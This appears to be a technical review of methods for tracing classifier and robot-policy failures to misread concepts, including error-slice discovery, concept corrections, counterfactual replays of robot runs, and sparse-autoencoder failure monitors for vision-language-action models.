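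A single misreading may be a fluke, and a developer who wants to improve a model needs to know which ones recur. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, look for "error slices", groups of inputs on which a model fails systematically. Earlier methods often used a separate language model to describe what the images in a group had in common, and the description might have nothing to do with how the classifier worked. CB-SLICE uses the classifier's own concept values. It starts from the validation images that the model classified wrongly and has three steps:

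1. **Filter the concepts.** For each true class, average every concept's ECTP score over the errors and keep the ten highest-scoring concepts. Pool the concepts kept for all classes.
2. **Group the errors.** Convert each remaining concept value to a logit, ln(ĉ/(1 − ĉ)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1 (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.02 becomes about −3.9). Fit a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the errors as several overlapping clouds of points and gives each image a probability of belonging to each cloud.
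3. **Name the groups.** Change one concept at a time and measure how much an image's group membership shifts, using a score built like ECTP. The concepts with the largest average shifts become the group's "keyword-concepts". Each keyword comes with the value the model gave it, and the true labels show whether that value was right.

The second step minimises L_GMM + λ(L_true + L_pred). L_GMM measures how badly the clouds fit the logits. The other two losses are low when an image's group predicts both its true concepts and the concepts the model assigned, so images in a good group share the same true concepts and the same errors. A separate score ranks the groups for human inspection. It is higher for groups in which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer and the images lie close together, and lower for very small groups.

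Konforti and colleagues' decision rule receives concept values rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding reduces leakage, but it also makes it easy to see that ECTP gives little weight to confident misreadings. Setting a concept to the value the rule already received changes nothing, so one of ECTP's two terms is always zero. The other is the effect of flipping the concept, multiplied by the smaller of ĉ and 1 − ĉ. If a concept is present but ĉ is 0.02, ECTP counts only a fiftieth of the effect of correcting it. CB-SLICE already has the true concept labels for these images because its second step uses them, so the filter could also use them to rank concepts by how often correcting them repairs an error.

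### How well the groups match known weaknesses

The experiments use four datasets, each with two groups of images on which the researchers expected the model to fail.

- **Waterbirds** consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, only 184 of 3,682 landbirds appear on water, and only 56 of 1,113 waterbirds appear on land.
- **CelebA** contains photographs of faces, which the model classifies as male or female using 39 other attributes. Blond men are one of the weak groups. (The paper gives the other as women with heavy makeup, but its accuracy table divides women by lipstick instead, and the model does worse on those without it.)
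- **MetaShift** shows cats mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.
- **MNIST-Sum** shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the model has to give their sum. The researchers coloured 90 per cent of the (1,1) pairs red and used a tenth of the usual number of (2,2) pairs.

Precision@10 is the share of the ten most typical images in the best-matching discovered group that belong to the known group. The second measure is the known group's share of all images in that discovered group. The table gives results for sequentially trained models, with the best competing method for each measure.

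| Dataset | Precision@10, CB-SLICE | Precision@10, best other | Share, CB-SLICE | Share, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 (Domino) | 0.70 | 0.25 (HiBug2) |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 0.63 (Domino) | 0.66 | 0.51 (HiBug2) |
| MetaShift | 0.82 | 0.83 (GEORGE) | 0.76 | 0.69 (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 | 0.50 (HiBug2) | 0.90 | 0.56 (HiBug2) |

Domino groups images in a space shared by pictures and text, and GEORGE clusters the model's internal representations within each class. HiBug2 tries combinations of up to three concepts and keeps those with below-average accuracy. Spotlight looks for regions of high error, and k-means only groups similar images. Neither ever exceeded a precision of 0.21 on a concept-bottleneck model.

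Part of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from looking only at wrong decisions, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. The accuracy figures for Waterbirds imply that the sequential model misclassified about 115 of 3,696 validation images. About 28 of these errors were landbirds on water and about 23 were waterbirds on land. If the errors were divided into large groups at random, a known group's share would average about 0.22, close to the best rival's 0.25. CB-SLICE's 0.70 is far higher, so its clustering clearly contributes too. Running k-means on the errors alone would show how much. With ten groups for 115 errors, a typical group has about a dozen images, which is not many for deciding which concepts matter.

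The researchers also changed parts of the method to see which helped. On Waterbirds, using all the concepts instead of the filtered ones lowered every measure of quality. On MNIST-Sum, combining all three losses worked best, and replacing the mixture model with a linear layer made group membership up to about 10 points worse at predicting concepts. Switching to a different image network on Waterbirds left the sequential model's precision almost unchanged, at 0.79, but lowered the known group's share from 0.70 to 0.61.

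These numbers describe the groups, but the evidence that the keywords explain the errors consists of examples. In one Waterbirds group, the model classified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly marking them as medium-sized. About 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so the size error plausibly caused the misclassification. The background can't be the whole explanation, because the model classified about 80 per cent of landbirds on water correctly. But Konforti and colleagues don't report how many errors in a group disappear when someone corrects its keywords, which would test the explanation directly.

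In another example, the model confidently misclassified the right-hand 3 in (3,3) pairs as a 2 and predicted a sum of 5. ECTP tends to miss confident mistakes like this. But MNIST-Sum has only nine concepts, and a filter that keeps ten per class removes none of them, so the example doesn't show that the filter keeps confidently misclassified concepts on datasets with many concepts.

### Errors on correctly read concepts

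Konforti and colleagues argue that when a decision depends on concept predictions, systematic errors "must originate from these concept predictions". But the decision rule can also err when the concepts are correct, as Steinmann and colleagues had already noted. CB-SLICE's own results include clear cases: for (1,1) pairs without the red colour and for (2,2) pairs, it found groups whose keywords were all correct, yet the model got every one of these sums wrong.

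The list of concepts is not the source of the errors here, because a linear rule can add the digits. Such a rule can give each possible total s the score 2st − s², where t is the true sum. Since t is a weighted sum of the digit concepts, the score is linear in them, and it is highest when s = t. Training used only 25 examples of each rare pair and produced a different rule.

Correcting concepts cannot repair such an error, but setting a concept to a false value can. The model gets all the red (1,1) pairs right, so setting "red" to 1 for an uncoloured pair would almost certainly produce the right sum. Like raising y in the invented tree, this would repair the decision by making the description wrong. A score such as ECTP, which measures only how much the decision shifts, could easily rank "red" near the top.

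Konforti and colleagues interpret groups with correct keywords as a sign that some combination of concepts was rare in training. For example, blond men without a big nose make up about 1.5 per cent of the men in CelebA, while blond women without a big nose make up about 22 per cent of the women. This can help in choosing which examples to collect. But five correct keywords don't guarantee that the model predicted all 39 attributes correctly, so running the decision rule on the true values of all 39 is the safer test.

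### Reusing a correction on similar images

If two errors have the same cause, a correction that repairs one should often repair the other. Steinmann and colleagues applied this idea by adding a memory to a concept-bottleneck model. When the model makes a mistake and someone corrects its concepts, the memory stores the correction with the image's encoding, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept predictor. The model then compares each new image's encoding with the stored ones. If the closest is within a distance t_d, the model reuses the correction stored with it. Otherwise, it decides as usual. The researchers chose the largest t_d at which reused corrections did not reduce accuracy.

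The memory contains a mistake from the validation images only if the answer was wrong and the share of correctly read concepts was below a threshold. This should exclude most errors that come from the decision rule alone.

The test on bird photographs was fairly easy because the memory held corrections for clean photographs, and the test used the same photographs with noise, blur or changed colours. Accuracy rose from 5.0 to 88.7 per cent on the images that matched a stored mistake, and from 64.8 to 69.1 per cent on the full set.

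A test with handwritten digits gives better evidence about shared causes, because the stored corrections came from different images. The model had to recognise the digit, which served as the concept, and say whether it was even or odd. Its training data was missing 95 per cent of the nines. Reusing corrections raised accuracy from 22.5 to 93.7 per cent on the matched images and from 91.2 to 94.0 per cent overall, while further training on the same corrected images reached 91.8 per cent. On digits whose colours had misled the model during training, further training did better than reusing corrections, with 88.1 per cent accuracy against 74.9 per cent.

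The memory can also pick out images for a person to check. On the misleadingly coloured digits, it distinguished wrong decisions from right ones considerably better than the model's confidence did, but on ordinary bird photographs the two were about equal.

A stored correction can change many concepts, so reusing it successfully doesn't show which one was responsible. To see how many corrections the bird images needed, Steinmann and colleagues corrected detected errors one concept group at a time, in the order given by ECTP. The first ten of the 28 groups produced about 60 per cent of the possible improvement, and corrections beyond the 19th group added almost nothing. Either many of the errors can be fixed only by correcting many concepts, or ECTP often ranks the important concepts late, and the average curve doesn't show which.

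### Strengthening every concept that is present

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger correction experiment. The model computes one list of concept values from a picture and another from the name of each possible class, then picks the class whose list best matches the picture's. The researchers raised the value of every concept labelled as present in a picture by a fixed amount.

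| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors fixed | Correct decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of objects) | 81.74% | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| Bird photographs | 76.46% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |

The last two columns have different denominators, and correct decisions far outnumber errors. On ImageNet, the intervention repaired about 3,750 wrong decisions and spoiled about 1,090 correct ones. On the bird images, it repaired about 830 and spoiled about 440, more than one new error for every two repairs. Larger increases spoiled substantially more correct decisions.

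As a control, Shi and colleagues raised the same number of values in each picture but shuffled which concepts they belonged to. Accuracy fell to 53.54 per cent on the birds and 81.08 per cent on ImageNet, so the gain depended on raising the right concepts.

It may also have depended on information about the true class. An object detector had searched each training picture only for concepts associated with its true class. If the concept labels for the test pictures were made the same way, every concept marked as present would also be associated with the true class, and raising those values would partly reveal it. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, since shuffling the concepts destroys that information too.

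Even with perfect labels, raising the values of all the present concepts at once can't show which one the model had underestimated, and it leaves falsely detected concepts unchanged. In a separate example from Shi and colleagues, the model answered "barbershop" largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the picture contained no such sign. They corrected the decision by setting this concept to zero in the list for the class "barbershop". But that edit changes the decision rule, so it would also affect pictures that do contain the sign. Lowering the picture's own value for the sign would have tested whether the false detection caused the error.

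### Decisions by people, and decisions in sequence

None of these experiments asked people to look at the concept values behind a wrong decision and find the one responsible. Koh and colleagues and Steinmann and colleagues used stored labels to simulate a person's corrections. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, doctoral students supplied the true concept labels, but an algorithm chose which concepts to correct. Shi and colleagues showed people 100 ImageNet pictures with the correct class and asked them to compare the five leading concepts from two methods. The participants found the new model's concepts more relevant in 55 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the version. However, someone can prefer an explanation and still be unable to find the mistake in it. A direct test would show people a mix of errors caused by misread concepts and by faulty rules, then check their answers by correcting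 the concepts they named.

All the experiments also measure how a correction affects one decision about a fixed picture. The model's answer doesn't change the next picture in the dataset, whereas a robot that wrongly opens a microwave changes the scene for its next decision.

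## Experiments on concept-based policies that act over many steps

Each action changes what the policy observes next, so the policy may recover from an early error in predicting a concept and then fail because of a later one. Explaining the failure therefore requires finding both the mispredicted concept and the step where the error caused the failure.

### The first error and the decisive error

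Suppose a robot has ten steps to serve a cup of juice from a dispenser, and one run goes like this:

- At step 3, the cupboard is already open, but the policy's value for "cupboard open" is too low, so it chooses to open the cupboard again. The arm pulls on the open door and nothing changes.
- At step 4, the policy reads the door correctly and takes out a cup. At step 5, it puts the cup down slightly to one side of the spout.
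- At step 7, the policy misreads "cup under spout" as true and starts the dispenser. The juice runs onto the table, and the robot has no skill that can get it back.
- At step 10, time runs out and the cup is empty.

The first error came at step 3, which is where counting for the completion rate would stop. The decisive error, without which the run would probably have succeeded, came at step 7. If the time limit had left the robot no spare steps, the step it lost at the cupboard could also have been decisive.

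### Replaying a run with one concept corrected

A replay can test whether a misreading was decisive:

1. Restore the scene, the robot and anything the policy remembers to their state just before step t.
2. Correct one concept value and let the policy choose its action.
3. Leave all later concept values alone, let the policy run to the end, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Repeat this many times, and do the same number of reruns without the correction.

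The effect of correcting concept j at step t is

E(t, j) = P(success | ĉ_j corrected at t) − P(success | nothing corrected),

where both probabilities refer to runs that restart just before step t.

The uncorrected reruns are necessary because a second attempt may succeed by luck. Suppose the robot puts the cup in a slightly different place each time, and the policy misreads the cup's position in 40 per cent of runs. A restart from step 3 then succeeds 60 per cent of the time with or without the correction, so the effect is zero. Someone who corrected step 3 and replayed the run only once would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing it succeed and wrongly blaming the cupboard error. By step 7, the cup is already in the wrong place, so uncorrected reruns from there always fail. If reruns with step 7 corrected succeed 95 per cent of the time, the effect is 0.95.

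Small effects take many reruns to detect. With 100 reruns of each kind and a success rate near 60 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so an effect of 10 points would be hard to tell from zero. A simulator can reduce this noise by reusing the random draws of the original run. The cup then lands in the same place, and the run still fails after the correction at step 3. Each draw has to be tied to an event, such as putting down the cup, rather than to a step number, because a corrected run may reach that event a step earlier.

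If a policy has memory, the tester also has to decide whether to correct the values it remembers. If the tester corrects only the current value in Wen and colleagues' tree with history, the tree will still use the wrong value one step later as the previous value. In a policy without memory, a correction that leaves the action unchanged can't affect the rest of the run, so the tester doesn't need to replay the run.

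After the spill, no correction can save the run. Letting an expert take over is one way to test whether a situation is still recoverable. *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robot manipulation, applies this test to whole scenes. Moving a hatch in either direction along one axis made a trained policy fail every time, while the expert still completed every run with the same random draws for the robot, the joint and the water. The failures therefore came from the policy, not an impossible scene. An expert's failure is weaker evidence that a situation is unrecoverable, because the benchmark's expert sometimes did worse than the policy.

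### Why physical robots seldom allow a replay

A simulator can save its complete state and reload it, but with a physical robot, someone has to put objects back, clean up spills and refill containers by hand, perhaps hundreds of times. Replaying the recorded motor commands doesn't reliably recreate the scene either. In *NestDex* (2026), a robot hand replaying a fixed sequence of commands grasped a water bottle in only three of ten trials, because contact with the bottle varied from trial to trial. It succeeded in seven of ten when its policy kept recalculating the commands from the latest measurements, and in nine of ten when the policy also smoothed them.

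An easier test keeps the recorded run fixed and measures only how a change affects the next action, but this can mislead. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tests driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. When researchers inserted reasoning in favour of acceleration at points along a normal drive, one model planned longer paths, as expected. When the same model drove a simulated route with the inserted reasoning at every step, it went slightly slower than usual, at 6.35 metres per second instead of 6.45. This is weak evidence that the car slowed down, because the test used only three random seeds, but the expected increase in speed clearly didn't appear.

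The same caution applies to *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which trains concept layers for simulated aircraft and racing cars. The paper defines a concept's effect as the change in the model's output when only that concept's representation changes. Its training method penalises effects from absent concepts and encourages the contributions of present concepts to add up to the expert's action. If they add up, it is simpler to attribute a single steering command to concepts, because correcting two concepts together has the sum of their separate effects. Their effects on the success of a whole drive need not add up, since a small steering error may be harmless on a straight road but cause a crash at the next bend.

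Corrections are also more complicated in this design. Each concept is a vector whose length encodes whether the concept is present and whose direction encodes how it appears in context. Someone who wants to switch on a missed concept has to supply a whole vector, which Rountree and colleagues draw from a separately trained model. The racing concepts are "left", "right" and "straight", and exactly one is true at a time, so a sensible correction has to change two of them together. These concepts are also close to being actions, so finding that the car turned left because "left" was active doesn't explain what it misidentified on the track.

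### Replaying crashes with different actions

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) replayed failures in simulators but changed actions instead of concepts. They ran a highway-driving policy for 1,000 episodes, 247 of which ended in a crash. For each crash, they went back five steps and searched for other action sequences that would have avoided it. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising candidates. A candidate had to avoid the crash when the other cars behaved exactly as before. Among those that did, the search favoured candidates that changed few actions, changed actions close to the crash, and also worked when the other cars behaved differently.

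The search found a way to avoid 89 per cent of the crashes. On average, the new sequences changed 1.5 of the five actions and succeeded 85 per cent of the time under other random conditions. The avoidable crashes often had more than one remedy, just as some wrong image classifications had several correcting sets. In a simulated tomato farm, the search found a successful sequence for all 62 failures, but the reported success rate under other weather was 0.0. An action that prevents a failure in one run can therefore be poor general advice.

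Gajcin and Dusparic compared their search with simpler ways of picking the step to change. Trying other actions at the steps where the policy's estimates for the best and worst actions differed most avoided only 23 per cent of the crashes. Picking the steps where the policy was least certain avoided 53 per cent. These methods changed one action at a time, while the full search could change several, so its 89 per cent is not directly comparable. The policy apparently does not usually go wrong at the steps where its estimates imply that the choice of action matters most.

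This kind of search could narrow down the possible causes of a concept-based policy's failure. A developer could first find an action whose replacement prevents the failure, then check which misread concept produced that action. Because the search specifies the actions up to the crash in advance, the developer would still have to run a final replay, correcting the concept and letting the policy choose all its later actions.

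Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether their explanations taught people to diagnose crashes. Sixty participants studied ten explained crashes and then judged nine new ones without explanations. One group's explanations showed which action to change and what to do instead, while the other group's showed only which action to change. The first group identified the responsible action 42.6 per cent of the time and found a way to prevent the crash in 17.0 per cent of cases, compared with 42.2 and 18.5 per cent for the second group. The first group nevertheless felt more confident that they understood the policy.

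### Correcting concepts on physical robots

The main physical experiment, from *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is a game of tag in which two defending robots try to keep two attackers away from a goal. The researchers trained the defenders' policy entirely in simulation, then ran it on small wheeled robots in an area about 1.8 metres square. The policy estimated each attacker's relative position and orientation, whether an attacker was within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, and which attacker to pursue.

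The defenders won 83 per cent of games in simulation but only 25 per cent on the physical robots. The mean squared error for orientation rose from 0.10 to 3.48. If the true angles were spread evenly around the circle, a model that always predicted zero would have an error of about 3.29 (π²/3). A program then replaced the wrong concept values with true ones at every step of every game, using a motion-capture system that tracked all four robots. A robot with a single camera would not have this information. The table shows the win rates over 20 games.

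| Concepts corrected | Win rate on physical robots |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Range, strategy and target | 20% |
| All except strategy | 60% |
| Orientation and position | 80% |
| All five | 95% |

The policy's decision rule was the same throughout, so its incorrect concept values must have caused most of the losses. Orientation and position mattered most. But the program corrected the values at every step, so the results don't show which error caused a particular loss, or whether one correction at the right moment would have prevented it.

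Correcting everything except strategy did worse than correcting only orientation and position. The gap was four games in 20, which could be chance, but the researchers offer an explanation. They found that correcting range and target made the policy's own estimates of strategy less accurate. Correcting orientation and position alone also led to more collisions, which made opponents easier to tag. Corrections can interact over time in this way because each one changes where the robots go, and therefore what they have to estimate next.

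A second policy lacked the first policy's concepts for orientation and position but had a side channel for other information. Correcting its concepts lowered its win rate from 10 per cent to zero. The researchers could not correct the side channel, so any errors in it remained. But the missing concepts alone could explain the result, because the first policy, which had no side channel, also did not benefit when the researchers corrected only its other three concepts.

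### Choosing concepts by their long-term consequences

A concept may have no immediate use but matter later. In MiniGrid, a simulated maze, the location of a door is useful only if the agent can first get the key. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use such delayed consequences to decide which concepts a policy needs. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that a policy can expect after taking action a in state s, with rewards counting less the later they arrive. The distance between two states is

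D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

If two states have the same concept values but are far apart by this measure, the concepts hide a difference that matters. The closed microwave before and after heating is such a pair. Raman and colleagues call the largest distance between any two states with the same concept values the abstraction error, ε. An existing theorem then limits how much reward the policy loses by seeing only the concepts:

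loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

The factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. When γ is 0.99, a common value, the limit is 20,000ε, so it is useful mainly for comparing sets of concepts. The selection algorithm looks for a limited number of concepts that separate as many distant pairs as possible.

Raman and colleagues then corrected a random half of the selected concepts while the policies ran in four simulated environments: MiniGrid, CartPole (in which a cart balances a pole), and the Atari games Pong and Boxing. In every environment except CartPole, they trained the concept predictors for one pass through the data instead of 25, to leave enough errors to correct. After correction, policies with the algorithm's concepts earned more reward than those with concepts chosen by any other method: 40 per cent more in CartPole, 87 per cent more in MiniGrid, 4 per cent more in Pong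 and 0.5 per cent more in Boxing.

These percentages compare ways of selecting concepts, not how much the corrections helped, and the algorithm's policies were already ahead before any correction. For CartPole, the paper reports that correcting half the concepts raised reward by 7 per cent and correcting three quarters raised it by 30 per cent. Raman and colleagues list the ability to trace poor decisions to concept errors as an advantage of such policies, but their experiment measures average reward and doesn't trace individual failures.

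A variant of the algorithm also accounts for how accurately the model predicts each concept. This variant sometimes did worse after correction, because it had chosen concepts to suit the original errors. The best concepts for a policy may therefore depend on whether people will correct it.

### Importance to the policy and responsibility for a failure

A concept is important if the policy's average performance depends on it. It is responsible for a particular failure if correcting it at some step would have prevented that failure. For example, "cup under spout" is important whenever the robot serves juice, but if the policy predicts it correctly and the robot then drops the full cup, the concept is not responsible for the failure. A rarely used concept may have little effect on average performance and still fully explain one accident.

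Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, measured how important each concept is in policies that play Go on a 7×7 board. The concepts are groups of similar board positions rather than statements written by a person. A neural network turns each position into 128 numbers, and K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the positions into 64 groups. The policy receives only the group's number. The groups have no names, so a person can't read "concept 16" as they would read "door open". Pravetz leaves adding descriptions to future work. The groups also depend on the random starting point of the clustering. Repeating the clustering from other starting points gave an agreement score of 0.214, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance-level agreement.

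In one experiment, Pravetz took 500 positions and gave each one five wrong group numbers in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of these 2,500 overrides. The group number is the only information the policy receives, so hardly anything else could cause the moves. The percentage therefore mainly shows how often two groups lead to different moves, although Pravetz presents it as strong evidence that the concepts cause the moves.

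In a second experiment, Pravetz replaced the policy's move with a random legal one whenever a chosen concept was active, and played 500 games for each concept against a standard Go program. Removing concept 16, which was active in 15.4 per cent of positions, cut the win rate from 100 to 51.8 per cent. Removing the most common concept, active in 33.0 per cent, cut it only to 90.6 per cent. How often a policy uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to its importance. According to a figure caption, removing three other concepts raised the win rate, which is impossible if it was already 100 per cent. The strongest agent's average win rate elsewhere in the paper is 99.1 per cent, so any real improvement would be tiny.

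The win rates also depend on a weak opponent. Another of Pravetz's agents won 98 per cent of its games even though it put every position it met in play into the same group and so couldn't adapt its play to the board.

These experiments can't show that concept 16 was responsible for a particular loss. They replace good moves with random ones, which shows what happens without the concept. Attributing a loss to the concept would require testing what would have happened with the right value, and this system has no right value to substitute. A position belongs to whichever group the clustering assigns it to, so the policy can't misread a concept the way a robot can misread a door.

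The groups can also leave out information the policy needs. Pravetz applied the same method to the Atari game Breakout, where the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction. The groups did not capture either, and the average reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play.

### When every concept value is correct

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a different kind of failure in Pong. Their agents get almost perfect object positions from the game's memory and calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to play from these values, and a decision tree then imitates the network.

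The decision path for one position showed that the agent was comparing the heights of its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the game makes the enemy follow the ball, so the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball are almost perfectly correlated. When Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. An ordinary neural network failed in the same way, although maps of the image regions that influenced it had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

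The replay test could be misleading here. The invisible enemy still follows the ball, so putting its true position back into the concept values would probably restore the agent's play. A tester would then conclude that the missing position caused the loss. That would be true of the single game, but a developer who responded by improving the detection of enemy paddles would not fix the agent's reliance on the enemy's position. This weakness is clearer in another version of the game, where the enemy stops moving after it returns the ball. Its position is then visible and correct but no longer indicates where the ball is going, so there is no concept value to correct.

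Delfosse and colleagues instead removed the enemy from the list of objects that the agent could use. Agents trained this way could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible enemy. Looking at one decision path had been enough to suggest the problem, but the researchers had to change the game to confirm it.

The same paper also has some evidence that policies can tolerate many small misreadings. Delfosse and colleagues hid objects from the agents 5 per cent of the time and added random errors to the objects' positions, with a standard deviation of three pixels. Agents trained under these conditions with a neural network as their decision rule scored about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. Most of those misreadings can't have been decisive, so a list of every misread concept in a failed game would be mostly harmless errors.

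## Monitoring robot policies that have no concept layer

Most large robot policies don't estimate named concepts before they act. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Its developers train it to reproduce recorded demonstrations, and that training doesn't make any particular number inside the network stand for "the bowl is in the gripper". When such a policy fails, researchers have no concept value to correct. They have to look for concepts in the network afterwards, then find out whether those concepts contributed to the failure.

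Much of this research uses two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA is a single language model with seven billion parameters that outputs each action as a short series of tokens, the units these models process. π0.5 combines a backbone that processes the images and the instruction with a smaller "action expert" that refines random numbers into a sequence of movements over ten steps. In both models, a token can be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the token's activation.

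### Looking for a concept in the activations

The simplest method is a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's values, fitted to predict a labelled concept. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, fitted probes to a π0.5 policy that controlled a physical arm. For the task of putting a pot and its lid on a stove, probes on the backbone reached a median AUROC of 0.998 across concepts. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But probes on an untrained copy of the backbone still reached 0.87, because the image and the arm's joint readings pass through it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the policy has learned a concept, let alone that it uses it.

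Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, test for use as well as presence. In their method, BaTCAVe, a user supplies some inputs that show a concept, such as dark objects, and others that don't. The method fits a linear boundary between the two sets of activations, and the direction v across the boundary represents the concept. BaTCAVe then checks whether moving an activation h slightly along v would raise an output f, such as "avoid obstacle". Many boundaries may fit the examples, so it samples R of them and averages over P test inputs:

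s̄ = (1/RP) · Σ_p Σ_r 1[∇f(h_p)·v_r > 0]

The bracket equals 1 when the output would rise and 0 otherwise. BaTCAVe also reports how much the score varies between sampled directions. Sagar and colleagues recommend trusting an explanation fully only if the boundary separates the examples accurately and the variation is small.

One BaTCAVe experiment used a small wheeled robot trained to avoid an orange box. Many of the 20 engineering students surveyed expected the network to have learned the colour orange. BaTCAVe instead gave a high score to darkness, and varying the brightness of the box confirmed that darkness mattered. Other scores were too uncertain to use. For a simulated arm lifting a cube, the gripper's orientation scored 0.42 ± 0.49 for movement along one axis. That is almost the largest spread possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so some sampled directions must have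 scored near 0 and others near 1. BaTCAVe also covers only the concepts that someone thought to test, and its score describes a set of inputs rather than one failure.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder instead splits activations into components without using labels, and researchers name the components afterwards. The split is necessary because each number in an activation usually mixes information about many quantities, and information about a single quantity, such as the gripper's state, is spread over many numbers.

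MIND, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder to monitor a running VLA. The autoencoder approximates each activation h as a sum of fixed directions u_i, called features:

ĥ = b + Σ α_i·u_i

Here α_i ≥ 0 measures how strongly feature i is on, and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ α_i, where the first term penalises a poor approximation and the second, having many features on at once. For OpenVLA, the researchers used 16,384 features to approximate activations of 4,096 numbers, and chose λ so that about 50 features were on for each token.

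In one set of OpenVLA tasks, the approximation missed about 20 per cent of the variance in the activations. Even a much smaller gap can matter. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that captured 99.8 per cent of the variance at one layer of OpenVLA. When they replaced the layer's activations with the approximation, the success rate fell from 68 to 0.2 per cent. MIND only reads the activations, so it doesn't disturb the policy in this way. But the cause of a failure may lie in the part of the activations that the features don't capture, and a diagnosis based on the features would then miss it.

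### The naming rule

Ahmed and colleagues chose a fixed list of concepts before they examined any features. State concepts describe the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every simulated frame with the concepts that are true in it.

A feature "fires" when α_i exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest value it reached in training (0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent). For each concept and firing level, the researchers compute two numbers:

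- Precision is the share of the feature's firings during which the concept is true. It must be at least 0.9.
- Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature fires. It must be at least 0.05.

The feature must also fire at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall. The researchers then test the name on new episodes, using the same limits. In this test, the firings must come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode.

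The limits on precision and recall are very unequal. Suppose a feature fires 200 times, 190 of them while the bowl is in the gripper, and the bowl is in the gripper 2,000 times in total. The precision is 0.95 and the recall is 0.095, so the feature is named "bowl grasped" even though it doesn't fire more than 90 per cent of the time when the robot holds the bowl. When it fires, the bowl is probably in the gripper, but when it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the gripper isn't holding the bowl. It helps that several features can share a name, but MIND's diagnoses often depend on a feature that never fired.

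A named feature also differs from a concept value in a concept-bottleneck model. If the model's value for "bowl grasped" is high while the gripper is empty, the model has made a perception error. If a policy feature named "bowl grasped" fires while the gripper is empty, the policy may have made the same error, or the name may not fit the feature in that situation.

### The record and the alarm

At every step, MIND records five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on now, the share of frames in which it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off over the last 16. Without this history, detection AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on one set of OpenVLA tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another.

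The alarm adds up all these numbers, z_j, with fitted weights:

s = w₀ + Σ w_j·z_j

Ahmed and colleagues fit the weights by logistic regression to distinguish frames of successful episodes from frames of failed ones. From a failed episode they use only the frames after the failure began, because the robot may have been doing everything right until then. They take the start of the failure to be either the last time the robot drops the object or the point by which 90 per cent of successful episodes had reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever comes first. The alarm goes off when s stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. They set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the successful episodes used for fitting would trigger the alarm.

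### How the score splits into contributions

Let z̄_j be the average of z_j over successful frames, and s̄ the score that these averages give. Subtracting one score from the other gives

s − s̄ = Σ w_j·(z_j − z̄_j).

Each term shows how far one number is from its usual value and how much that raises or lowers the score. A concept's contribution is the sum of the terms for all features with that concept's name. This breakdown is exact, but when several inputs tend to change together, the fit can divide the weight between them in more than one way.

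In an invented example, a robot closes its gripper before it reaches a bowl. For each of three features, the alarm uses the share of recent frames in which that feature was on. The value of w₀ is −1.2.

| Feature | Weight w | Usual value z̄ | Value now z | Contribution w(z − z̄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
| Gripper near bowl | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
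| Bowl grasped | −3.0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.90 |

The usual score is −1.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −2.5, and the current score is −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3. The difference is 2.8, which is also the sum of the contributions. Logistic regression converts these scores to failure probabilities of about 8 and 57 per cent.

"Gripper closing next" contributes the most, and it is on while "gripper near bowl" is off. Ahmed and colleagues would call this an early decision to close the gripper rather than a misjudgement of where the bowl is, reasoning that the policy never represented the bowl as within reach. That conclusion relies on the "gripper near bowl" feature being off. The policy could still have represented the bowl as closer than it was in a way that no named feature captures, and the table would look the same.

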